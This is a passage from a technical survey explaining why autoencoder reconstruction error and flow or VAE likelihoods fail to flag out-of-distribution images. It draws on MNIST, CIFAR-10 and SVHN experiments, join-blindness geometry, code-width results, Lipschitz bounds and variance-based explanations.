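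An autoencoder with ReLU units, trained on a single cluster, reconstructed points in an area well outside the data almost perfectly, and better than points in much of the area inside the cluster. When the training data formed a parabola, the areas of near-perfect reconstruction outside the data were larger. Using a deeper network, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units, did not remove these areas.

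The output of a sigmoid unit, by contrast, levels off at 0 for very negative inputs and at 1 for very positive ones. The final layer adds up a fixed number of these bounded values, so every reconstruction stays within a bounded region and the error must grow once an input is far enough away. In Bouman and Heskes' experiment, the reconstructions from the sigmoid network trained on a single cluster followed the data to its ends but did not extend past them.

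With two clusters of training data, the sigmoid network had low errors in a band across the gap between them. A substantial area of the gap had a lower error than many of the training points, though no point in it had a lower error than all of them. The ReLU network also reconstructed part of the gap well. Bouman and Heskes guess that the weights of the units responsible had barely changed from their random starting values.

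An autoencoder with a one-number code can hardly avoid low error somewhere in the gap between two training clusters. If the clusters have codes near 0 and near 1, the decoder's output moves along a continuous path from one cluster to the other as the code increases from 0 to 1. Each point on this path can be encoded again to give a new code. If the autoencoder pulls points in the gap towards the nearer cluster, the new code is lower than the old one near 0 and higher than the old one near 1. The encoder and decoder are continuous, so the old and new codes must be equal somewhere in between. The decoder's output at that code lies in the gap, and the autoencoder reconstructs it exactly.

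Yoon and colleagues found the same effect when they trained an autoencoder with a one-dimensional code on two separate, evenly filled clusters. Some points halfway between the clusters had lower reconstruction errors than some of the training points. They attribute this to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder, and treat PCA, which reconstructs any point along its main axis, as the extreme case.

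Deep networks of sigmoid units are hard to train because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. ReLU replaced sigmoid units in most deep networks for this reason, although sigmoid units would seem safer for a detector.

### Searching for blind spots in MNIST

Two-dimensional clusters are very different from images, so Bouman and Heskes repeated the test on MNIST. Their network had two convolutional layers in the encoder, two in the decoder, and a code of only two numbers. All the convolutional layers used ReLU except the last, which used a sigmoid to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. They trained the network on the digits 4, 5 and 7.

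Bouman and Heskes studied an autoencoder whose code is two numbers, so each code is a point on a plane. They decoded points across the plane into images, fed each image back into the network and recorded the reconstruction error. The error mostly rose with distance from the training codes, but it was also low in a patch outside them, around (−4.2, −5.2). The image decoded from that point has some features of the training digits but doesn't look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. An error threshold high enough to accept even one training image would also accept this non-digit.

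Bouman and Heskes define their score as a mean squared error. With pixels between 0 and 1, a mean can't exceed 1, so these figures must be on another scale, probably a sum over pixels. Their ratio, about 600, is the same on either scale.

They then trained a network on 0s and 1s to see what happens between two well-separated groups. They found a very small area of low error where the two groups meet on the map. The image decoded from this area mixes features of a 0 and a 1, and its error was 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61. The network did not reconstruct the training images with codes near this area well.

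The comparison with training images is somewhat unfair. The decoder can produce any decoded image exactly, so that image's error depends only on whether the encoder maps it back to the same code. A real handwritten digit has details that a two-number code cannot represent, so it nearly always has some error. The networks might well have reconstructed a decoded 4 far better than a handwritten one too. But a detector's threshold is based on real images, so the detector would still accept the decoded non-digits.

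These images also came from a deliberate search, and an ordinary camera is unlikely to produce them. They matter most when someone is trying to evade the detector. A grid search is impractical with a larger code, so Bouman and Heskes suggest using gradient descent to find such images. They recommend this kind of check before anyone relies on an autoencoder.

A low-error patch outside the training codes is sometimes correct. The map for 0s and 1s had another such patch at the edge of the 1s, where few training images lay. Codes there decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a detector should accept.

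Whether a network had the blind spots depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal. In some runs, they disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Two networks with the same design and training data can therefore differ in what they miss, and an engineer who has only normal data can't detect the difference from the ordinary test errors.

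### Two lines and the plane between them

The experiments so far show that low error can extend between familiar groups, but they don't show which unfamiliar inputs an autoencoder will reconstruct well. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* gives a geometric answer that builds on the Pursuit of Subspaces hypothesis, a set of postulates about the geometry of neural networks from *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (Yamaç, Duman and colleagues, 2026).

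Familiar data often come in groups, such as the digits 4, 5 and 7. The theory treats each group, seen close up, as a flat subspace. Suppose one group lies on the line of points (t, 0, 0) in three-dimensional space and another lies on the line of points (0, t, 0). Their union is the two lines. Their join is the smallest flat subspace that contains both lines, the plane of all points (s, t, 0). Their meet is their intersection, which here is only the origin.

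If the network always returns the nearest point it can produce, the reconstruction error of an input is its distance from the learned range:

| Input | If the range is the union | If the range is the join | If the range is the meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), familiar | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0), unfamiliar, in the plane | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0, 1), unfamiliar, off the plane | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

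A network that has learned the join detects (1, 0, 1) but perfectly reconstructs (1, 1, 0), which lies on neither familiar line. The paper calls this join blindness. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both lines always has this blindness, because a linear map that can output (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) can also output their sum and, by the same reasoning, every other point in the plane.

A nonlinear network can in principle learn a range that is exactly the union, which is the best possible target. Any larger range that contains the union is at least as close to every unfamiliar input, so that input's error stays the same or falls. But the training loss is zero for both the union and the join, so minimizing it does not favor the union.

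In a toy experiment with two familiar subspaces, a linear autoencoder with a two-number code had an average error of 0.143 on new familiar points and 0.136 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU autoencoder with a code of the same width had average errors of 0.244 and 1.624, for an AUROC of 1.000, so code width didn't cause the difference. Nonlinearity doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will separate anomalies from familiar points, since Bouman and Heskes' networks were nonlinear and still reconstructed points between the groups.

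The theory explains blends of familiar groups better than extrapolation. In the example, (100, 0, 0) lies on a familiar line, so even a network that had learned the union exactly would reconstruct it with zero error, however far away the training points were. The paper attributes both interpolation and extrapolation to the network learning too broad a range, but to exclude (100, 0, 0), the network would have to learn where the data end along the line. A real network also may not reconstruct an input as the nearest point in its range, so actual errors can be larger than these distances.

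For real images, the researchers returned to the networks trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, whose image error had missed most 1s but caught most 8s. To find out why, they trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, with an added penalty for copying disturbed inputs, and measured how much it changed each code. They set thresholds for the image error and the code change so that the two together flagged about 5% of 4s, 5s and 7s.

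| Unfamiliar digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by code error | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

According to the paper, the first encoder discards whatever makes the 8s different and gives them codes like those of 5s. Their image error is therefore large, but their codes look ordinary. The unusual part of the 1s survives the encoding, so the first network can redraw them, but the second network can't reproduce their codes. After passing through both networks, many of the 1s look like 7s.

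One would expect this if 1s lie in the join of the familiar digits but outside their union. The evidence is indirect, though, because it shows that the code retains the shape of a 1, not that a 1 is a combination of 4s, 5s and 7s. The 9s are a different problem, which the paper attributes to a limit of pixel distance. By that measure, an anomaly can be so close to the familiar digits that it is hard to distinguish from them. Restricting the learned range to the union would not help much with 9s.

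Yoon and colleagues had earlier reached a similar idea by training on nine digits and testing on the tenth. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.902 when the missing digit was 8, but 0.661 for 4, 0.542 for 7, 0.537 for 9 and 0.131 for 1. They suggest that a network can assemble these last four digits from pieces of others. Laying a 4 over a 7, for example, gives something close to a 9.

An autoencoder trained on whole digits was also tested on two collections of images made from digits, one of fragments and one of recombined parts. Its AUROC was 0.523 on the fragments and 0.761 on the recombined images. None of these images is a weighted average of real digits, so interpolation in the narrow sense can't explain the result. The network seems to reconstruct each part separately and to have no way to judge whether the parts belong together.

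### When the code is too narrow

Making the code narrower reduces the range of inputs the network can reconstruct, so up to a point, fewer anomalies get through. If the code is too narrow, the network can no longer reconstruct familiar data well, and errors rise for all inputs.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* works out which information a linear autoencoder loses first. Suppose there are M equally common groups that share some directions of variation, while each also has directions of its own at right angles to the others'. Let σ₁² be the variance along a shared direction and σ₂² the variance within a group along one of its own directions. Only one group in M varies along any given private direction, so its variance over the whole dataset is σ₂²/M. The autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance, so it keeps the shared ones first whenever

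σ₁² > σ₂²/M

With ten groups, a direction that only one group uses needs more than ten times the variance of a shared direction for the autoencoder to prioritize it. In the extreme case, the autoencoder learns only the directions that all the groups share. The error on a familiar input is then as large as the part of the input that is specific to its group, as with (1, 0, 0) in the table of distances.

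The two-number code in Bouman and Heskes' MNIST network may have been too narrow in this sense. When the later paper rebuilt that network and widened the code to nine numbers, the AUROC for the digits 4, 5 and 7 rose from 0.866 to 0.893.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, varied the code width on medical images, and Yoon and colleagues did the same for MNIST with 9 as the missing digit. The table gives the AUROC of reconstruction error:

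| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Brain tumour scans | Digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 | – |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.473 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.841 | 0.825 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 | 0.614 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 | 0.525 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.868 | 0.506 |
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 | 0.546 |

The best code width is 4 for the X-rays, 32 for the brain scans and 8 for the digits. Using 4 instead of 32 lowers the AUROC for the brain scans by 0.16. Denouden and colleagues' results vary just as much within MNIST. When they trained on 2s, the AUROC fell from 0.900 at width 4 to 0.696 at width 64, but when they trained on 1s, it stayed at 0.998 or above at every width they tried.

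Cai and colleagues explain the pattern with information theory. They treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion, and the ideal autoencoder would return the healthy version. To do this, its code should carry exactly as much information as healthy scans contain. An autoencoder whose code can carry more also reproduces some of the lesion, and healthy detail is lost if the code carries less.

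That defines the right width but gives no way to find it, since nobody can directly measure how much information healthy scans contain. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors on medical images, found that changing the code width was the most effective way to control what passes through the code. It also observed that researchers still choose the width from test results, which requires examples of the anomalies.

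### Is the network just copying its input?

A simpler explanation is that the network learns to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) calls this the "identical shortcut", in which the network reconstructs normal and anomalous samples equally well. *Learning Unified Reference Representation for Unsupervised Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes identity mapping as a shortcut that networks take instead of learning what normal samples look like.

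Autoencoders do copy their inputs, or nearly copy them, when the code is wide. Yoon and colleagues gave an autoencoder a three-number code for two-number inputs, and it became almost an identity map. The photograph autoencoder from the previous section, whose code has three quarters as many numbers as the photograph, also came close to an identity map.

Cai and colleagues replied that a narrow enough code makes copying impossible. They assume that linear maps connect a code of d numbers to the layers on either side, which have D values each. Copying would then require the product of a D × d matrix and a d × D matrix to equal the D × D identity. This gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights, so they conclude that there is no solution if d is less than D/2. In fact, exact copying is impossible whenever d is less than D, because the product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D.

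In the chest X-ray experiment, D was 1,024. Errors fell as the code widened to 512 numbers, then levelled off. Even beyond 512, abnormal images had higher errors than new healthy ones, so the network still did not copy every input perfectly.

But the proof shows only that some inputs can't be copied through a narrow code. The linear network for pairs still copies (10, 10), even though it can't copy (0.5, −0.5). A detector fails if its network can copy the anomalies it encounters, which a narrow code may allow. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks reconstructed some abnormal regions even with a narrow code, and they attribute this to the networks' ability to generalize.

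Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for MNIST partly to settle whether autoencoders reconstruct anomalies by copying their inputs. No network can copy arbitrary 784-pixel images through two numbers, yet theirs reconstructed a non-digit with an error of 0.014. They take this as proof that copying does not cause the problem. The result proves that an autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies without copying, but copying can still be the main cause in networks with much wider codes.

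Even those networks may copy selectively. An identity function would reproduce random noise exactly, but when the photograph autoencoder received images with added random noise, its peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 57.15 to 26.49 decibels, a more than thousandfold increase in squared error.

Yoon and colleagues' MNIST autoencoder reproduced blank images, fragments of digits and handwritten characters from other alphabets, but it failed on a picture of a shirt. They also trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and used its reconstruction error to distinguish other images from CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 1.0 for random noise but 0.175 for the house numbers in SVHN, which the autoencoder usually reconstructed better than CIFAR-10 images. An autoencoder that copied its inputs would have had about the same error on every source, and every AUROC would have been close to 0.5.

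## Why does one network fit similar datasets almost equally well?

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder that failed on random noise but rebuilt house numbers well must have learned something that applies to house numbers and not to noise. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. A trained network has one set of weights and applies it to every input, whichever dataset the input comes from.
2. Most of the reconstruction error, or of the likelihood, depends on low-level features, and little of it on what the image shows.
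3. Similar datasets share those low-level features.
4. Weights that fit one dataset therefore nearly fit the other, and the scores of the two datasets overlap.

Nobody disputes that a network reuses its weights across datasets, but the claims about low-level features need evidence. Most of that evidence comes from likelihood models, so it applies only indirectly to plain autoencoders. When two datasets are very close in pixel space, though, the network's smoothness alone explains why their reconstruction errors overlap.

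### What smoothness implies

Write r(x) = g(f(x)) for the reconstruction of x. The map r is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

‖r(x) − r(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

In words, moving the input by some distance moves the reconstruction at most L times as far. Let e(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖ be the unsquared reconstruction error. By the triangle inequality,

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ ‖(x − r(x)) − (y − r(y))‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖r(x) − r(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖

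So two inputs that lie close together have similar errors, even if only one of them comes from the training source.

Extending this to whole datasets requires a distance between distributions. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a way of drawing x and y together so that x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average of ‖x − y‖ that any coupling can achieve (strictly, the limit that couplings can approach). Under every coupling, the difference between the two mean errors is the average of e(x) − e(y), which is at most (1 + L) times the average of ‖x − y‖. Choosing the best coupling gives

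|mean error on P − mean error on Q| ≤ (1 + L) W₁(P, Q)

The bound follows from standard results. *BEGAN* (2017), a paper on image generation, shows that the gap between two mean autoencoder losses is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of those losses. *Sinkhorn AutoEncoders* (2018) proves that an L-Lipschitz map increases a Wasserstein distance by a factor of at most L. A formula in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) gives a shorter proof. In that formula, W₁ is the largest difference in means that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between P and Q, and the bound follows because e(x)/(1 + L) is 1-Lipschitz.

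Suppose L = 1 and the datasets are 0.5 apart. Their mean errors then differ by at most 1. If the errors within each dataset follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, even the maximum gap of 1 gives an AUROC of only about 0.64.

The bound is weak when L is large, and ordinary training does nothing to keep L small. With L = 50, the same two datasets could have mean errors 25.5 apart. The bound is also weak for images that are far apart in pixels, as most images are. Two greyscale images that differ by the full range from 0 to 1 in 100 of their 784 pixels are √100 = 10 apart. With L = 1, their errors could differ by anything from 0 to 20, which allows both perfect detection and complete failure.

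For distant images, smoothness can even help the detector. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) uses the fact that a smooth decoder cannot accurately rebuild two distant inputs from nearly the same code. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image are 10 apart, their codes are 0.5 apart, the decoder is 1-Lipschitz and the familiar image has an error of 3. The two reconstructions are at most 0.5 apart, so the unfamiliar image has an error of at least 10 − 3 − 0.5 = 6.5. This probably explains the large errors on the 8s that received codes like those of 5s.

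Smoothness therefore explains why a detector struggles with a very slightly altered photograph, but not why a network trained on clothes can rebuild handwritten digits, which depends on features that the two kinds of image share.

### How much of the likelihood is local

The most direct test is to build a model that can use local structure and nothing else. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, restricted PixelCNN to the 24 earlier pixels that lie no more than three rows or columns away from the one it is predicting. Images sampled from this local model have plausible texture but show nothing recognisable. The table gives bits per dimension, where lower means more likely:

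| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The local model can't capture the overall shape of a shoe or a shirt, but it still assigns digits a higher likelihood than clothes. Long-range structure accounts for 0.11 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST, or about 86 bits per image. Under the full model, a digit takes about 1,000 fewer bits than an item of clothing, so the 86 bits that could reflect the shape of clothes are far too few to reverse the order. On CIFAR-10, long-range structure accounts for about 400 bits per image, and the corresponding gap is about 3,000 bits.

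Zhang and colleagues also varied how distant a pixel the local model could use as context. Increasing the limit from two pixels to five improved the fit to Fashion-MNIST from 2.93 to 2.88 but worsened it on MNIST from 1.48 to 1.51 and on KMNIST from 2.43 to 2.47. They conclude that image datasets do not share long-range features. The changes are small, and closely related models in the paper varied by about 0.02 between random seeds, but colour images showed the same trend.

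An even cruder measure ranks images much as Glow does. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) took the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each size of difference is, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. They compared these totals with Glow's likelihoods using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was above 0.83 whether Glow had trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or 80 Million Tiny Images. It rose above 0.95 for small Glow models trained only on 8 × 8 patches.

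Correlations like these could arise if texture and content went together, so Schirrmeister and colleagues separated the two. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They built images with the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another. Each combined image looks like the picture that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the picture that supplied the phases.

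Resizing can have a similar effect. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites a detector by Heng and colleagues that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged to match the larger ones. When Heng's group shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502. Both tests used the same pictures, but enlarging an image blurs it, and the detector had apparently been responding to the blur.

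### Comparing networks trained on different data

If datasets share the features that matter most, networks trained separately on them should behave alike. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images. For every pair of models, the correlation between their likelihoods for the same images was above 0.96. The correlation was 0.85 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. This is a serious problem for a detector, which is useful only if its ranking of images depends on its training data.

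Glow produces its latent numbers in three stages, and the models did differ in the last one. Its contribution to the likelihood had an average correlation of only 0.26 between models, against 0.99 for the full likelihood. When the researchers swapped the last-stage numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image and ran the model backwards, each result showed the object from the image that had supplied its last-stage numbers. So Glow does represent objects, but they have little influence on the full likelihood.

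In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in autoencoders. A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes, with the lowest closest to the pixels. They trained one on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, gave both encoders the same images and compared the features layer by layer. The two networks' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less strongly in later ones.

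They then tested which layers the good reconstructions depend on. Normally the encoder computes every code from the image. In this test, the model instead generated the lowest codes from the ones above them, so that fine detail from the image could no longer reach the decoder. In a CelebA portrait, sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The Fashion-MNIST model, which normally rebuilds digits about as well as clothes, turned digits into something more like clothes. The table gives the average bits per dimension for this model, which used black-and-white versions of the images:

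| Codes generated by the model | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.317 |
| Lowest layer | 0.476 | 0.601 |
| Lowest two layers | 0.579 | 0.881 |

The digits lose their advantage as soon as the lowest layer stops carrying information from the image. In a four-layer model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN kept its advantage until the two lowest layers both stopped carrying this information. Havtorn and colleagues conclude that the lowest codes are generic enough to describe many kinds of image, and that unfamiliar images are in-distribution with respect to these features. This experiment is the closest of these to the plain autoencoder.

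### How a flow learns reusable rules

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flow models to see how training on one dataset produces a good fit to another. RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the values in the image as they are and changes the rest:

new value = (old value + t) × exp(s)

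A small network computes t and s from the unchanged values. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training pushes s upwards. But a large s also magnifies the new value, making it less likely under the Gaussian at the end of the flow unless the old value plus t is close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high only if −t is an accurate prediction of the old value.

With the common checkerboard arrangement, every pixel to be predicted has visible neighbours. The network can learn, for instance, that a pixel surrounded by black is black, which is true of digits as well as shoes. The small networks in a RealNVP trained only on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images easily predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits.

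Hiding whole halves of the image did not prevent this. In a flow with three coupling layers, trained on clothes, the first layer predicted the bottom half from the top half badly, but the second and third predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. Training on clothes can't teach a network to work out the top of a digit from its bottom. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. The flow had learned a general way to pass an image through its layers, much as an autoencoder with a wide code does.

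### Why the failure has a direction

Shared features can't be the whole cause, since they don't explain why reconstruction error failed for the network trained on KMNIST but not for the one trained on MNIST.

Likelihood models still show the same one-sidedness. Bomatter and colleagues trained continuous flows by flow matching, a recent method in which a network learns to gradually turn noise into images. The model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN, while the one trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.980 on CIFAR-10.

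The second figure looks like a success, but it may owe little to what the model learned about house numbers. Suppose two models ranked all images identically. Whenever one had an AUROC of 0.1, the other would have 0.9, because every pair of images that one gets wrong, the other gets right. The two AUROCs would add up to 1. Two perfect detectors would add up to 2. The sum therefore gives a rough idea of how much the choice of training data affects the ranking:

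| Datasets A and B | Trained on A | Trained on B | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.492 | 1.01 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.105 | 0.980 | 1.09 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.108 | 1.000 | 1.11 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.179 | 0.999 | 1.18 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.496 | 0.728 | 1.22 | Bomatter and colleagues |

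All five sums are much closer to 1 than to 2. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are near in both low-level features and meaning, it made almost no difference which one the model had trained on. (Both of those models started from one trained on the Tiny Images, which may have made them more alike.)

A simple calculation separates the effect of sharing from the effect of direction. The bits that a model trained on P needs for images from Q are the bits that a model trained on Q would need, plus a penalty for training on the wrong dataset. Shared features keep the penalty small. Zhang and colleagues' local models, which they also used to compress images, provide an example. The table gives bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet shrunk to the same size:

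| | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 4.02 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 3.51 | 3.82 |

The penalty for training on the wrong dataset is 4.02 − 3.82 = 0.20 bits for ImageNet images and 3.51 − 3.25 = 0.26 bits for CIFAR-10 images, an increase of 5% to 8%. But ImageNet images take 0.57 more bits than CIFAR-10 images even when each dataset has its own model. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty adds to this difference, so ImageNet images come out 0.77 bits less likely, which is the order a detector needs. For the model trained on ImageNet, the penalty offsets only part of the difference, so CIFAR-10 images come out 0.31 bits more likely than the ImageNet images, even though the model was not trained on them.

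Squared error splits in the same way. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves this for an ideal denoiser, a model that returns the best possible estimate of a clean image from a noisy one. The gap in mean error between unfamiliar and familiar data equals the difference in how hard the two are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser, plus a mismatch term that is never negative. If the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise by more than the mismatch term, they have the lower error. The two most strongly reversed pairs in the paper's benchmark fit this account.

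The same explanation would fit the KMNIST result if digits are easier to reconstruct than Japanese characters. After training on characters, the errors would overlap because digits' being easier would offset the penalty for unfamiliar data. After training on digits, the characters' difficulty and the penalty would both raise the errors on characters. Why some images are easier for almost any model is a separate question, related to how simple they are.

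Havtorn and colleagues suggest another explanation for the direction of the reversal. Complex training data should produce varied low-level features that also cover simple images, while simple training data should produce a narrower set that does not cover complex ones. The penalty would then be larger for the model trained on simple data. That may well hold for clothes and digits, but in the example above, the model trained on ImageNet, the more varied collection, had the slightly larger penalty. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) observes that the reversal is most pronounced when the training data are the more complex set, which either explanation would predict.

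### A default that the design can change

A different architecture can reduce this failure. The preference for local features comes partly from convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions in Glow with fully connected layers, which have no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST images rose from 0.15 to 0.81. The correlation between the likelihoods of models trained on the two datasets fell from 0.85 to −0.2. However, the new network modelled the density of Fashion-MNIST much less well, needing 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

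Kirichenko and colleagues kept the convolutions but added a narrow layer to the small networks that predict the hidden pixels. As they narrowed it from 100 numbers to 10, the likelihood of MNIST fell while that of Fashion-MNIST stayed the same, and the reversal disappeared. The change helped less with CelebA, where SVHN remained slightly more likely than faces.

They also replaced RealNVP's pixel input with the 1,792 features that EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, computes for each image. The AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.063 to almost 1 for the model trained on CelebA, but only from 0.060 to 0.733 for the one trained on CIFAR-10. Even with such features, likelihood is not a reliable guide to detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a simple density model of another classifier's features became steadily better at detecting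 unfamiliar images as its fit to familiar ones got worse.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain why one network fits similar datasets almost equally well. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly. But it still gave SVHN, which was not part of the training, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. They also prove that the training objective doesn't determine the density away from the training points. For any bounded density and any finite training set, another density has the same value at every training point and an arbitrarily high value at any chosen finite set of other points. As with reconstruction error, the architecture and the training procedure determine which one the model learns.

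Havtorn and colleagues go further and call the generalisation of low-level features "both expected and desirable". Results from image compression support this view. Zhang and colleagues trained a local model of 2.75 megabytes on CIFAR-10 alone, and it compressed full-size ImageNet photographs to 3.24 bits per dimension, compared with 5.12 for PNG. The same model trained on shrunken ImageNet images did slightly worse, at 3.29. A compressor should work on pictures unlike its training set, and a model that assigned density only to its training images would also fail on new images from the same source.

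On this view, the density model is sound, and the mistake is using its total likelihood to judge what an image shows. Havtorn and colleagues therefore changed the score but not the training. This defence is weaker for an autoencoder used only for detection, such as one that inspects railway track, because being able to reconstruct a crack has no benefit there.

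## Why do some out-of-distribution inputs score better than the training data?

If a network could not tell an unfamiliar dataset from its training data, the AUROC would be about 0.5. A CIFAR-10 model has an AUROC near 0.1 on images of house numbers, so overlap between the datasets can't be the whole explanation, and something about the house numbers must improve their scores. Researchers have described it as low variance, low entropy, low complexity or low dimension, which are related but distinct. They also disagree about whether the problem is the models or the use of likelihood as a score.

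### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

Write m(x) for the density that a trained model assigns to x. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated its logarithm near a point x₀ by a quadratic function:

log m(x) ≈ log m(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀)

Here g is the slope at x₀, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-likelihood curves. They averaged this over the training distribution P and over the unfamiliar distribution Q, then subtracted one average from the other. If both distributions have mean x₀, only the last term survives:

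mean log m on Q − mean log m on P ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The log-likelihood curves downwards around a peak, so H is negative. If Q also varies less than P in every direction, Σ_Q − Σ_P is negative too. The trace of their product is then positive, and the unfamiliar data have the higher average likelihood.

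To apply this to real images, Nalisnick and colleagues needed a flow whose curvature they could calculate. Ordinary Glow stretches space by a different amount for each image, and in their CIFAR-10 model it was this stretching term that favoured SVHN. They trained a version that stretches space equally for all images, and SVHN still came out more likely. For this version the formula becomes

mean log m on SVHN − mean log m on CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2s²

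The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variances, summed over the image, exceed SVHN's in the three colour channels. The a's depend on the learned weights, and s² is the variance of the Gaussian at the end of the flow. Since the weights enter only as squares, the result can't be negative, whatever their values.

This explanation fits several other observations. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged, as expected if the gap doesn't depend on the weights. ImageNet has the largest variance of the photograph collections tested, and an ImageNet model gives higher likelihoods to the others than to ImageNet itself. Pulling every pixel towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. In the extreme case, an image of one constant colour took 0.589 bits per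 dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, about a sixth of what a CIFAR-10 photograph takes.

Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and real images lie far from the average image they expand it around. Total variance can also be misleading. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian to raw CIFAR-10 pixels. Its log-density is exactly quadratic, yet it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly. A fitted Gaussian's log-density curves most sharply in the directions where its training data vary least. SVHN images must stray further from the mean than CIFAR-10 images in some of those directions, by enough to outweigh their smaller overall variance.

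### Why the most likely points never turn up

An artificial example removes the approximation. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its log-likelihood is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, and the average of ‖x‖² over the training data is 784. Now take unfamiliar data with the same mean but a quarter of the variance, so that the average of ‖x‖² is 196. On average they gain

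½ (784 − 196) = 0.375 × 784 = 294 nats

The log-likelihoods of the training points have a standard deviation of about 20 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), and those of the unfamiliar points about 5. Practically every unfamiliar point therefore has a higher log-likelihood than every training point, and the AUROC is 0 to many decimal places.

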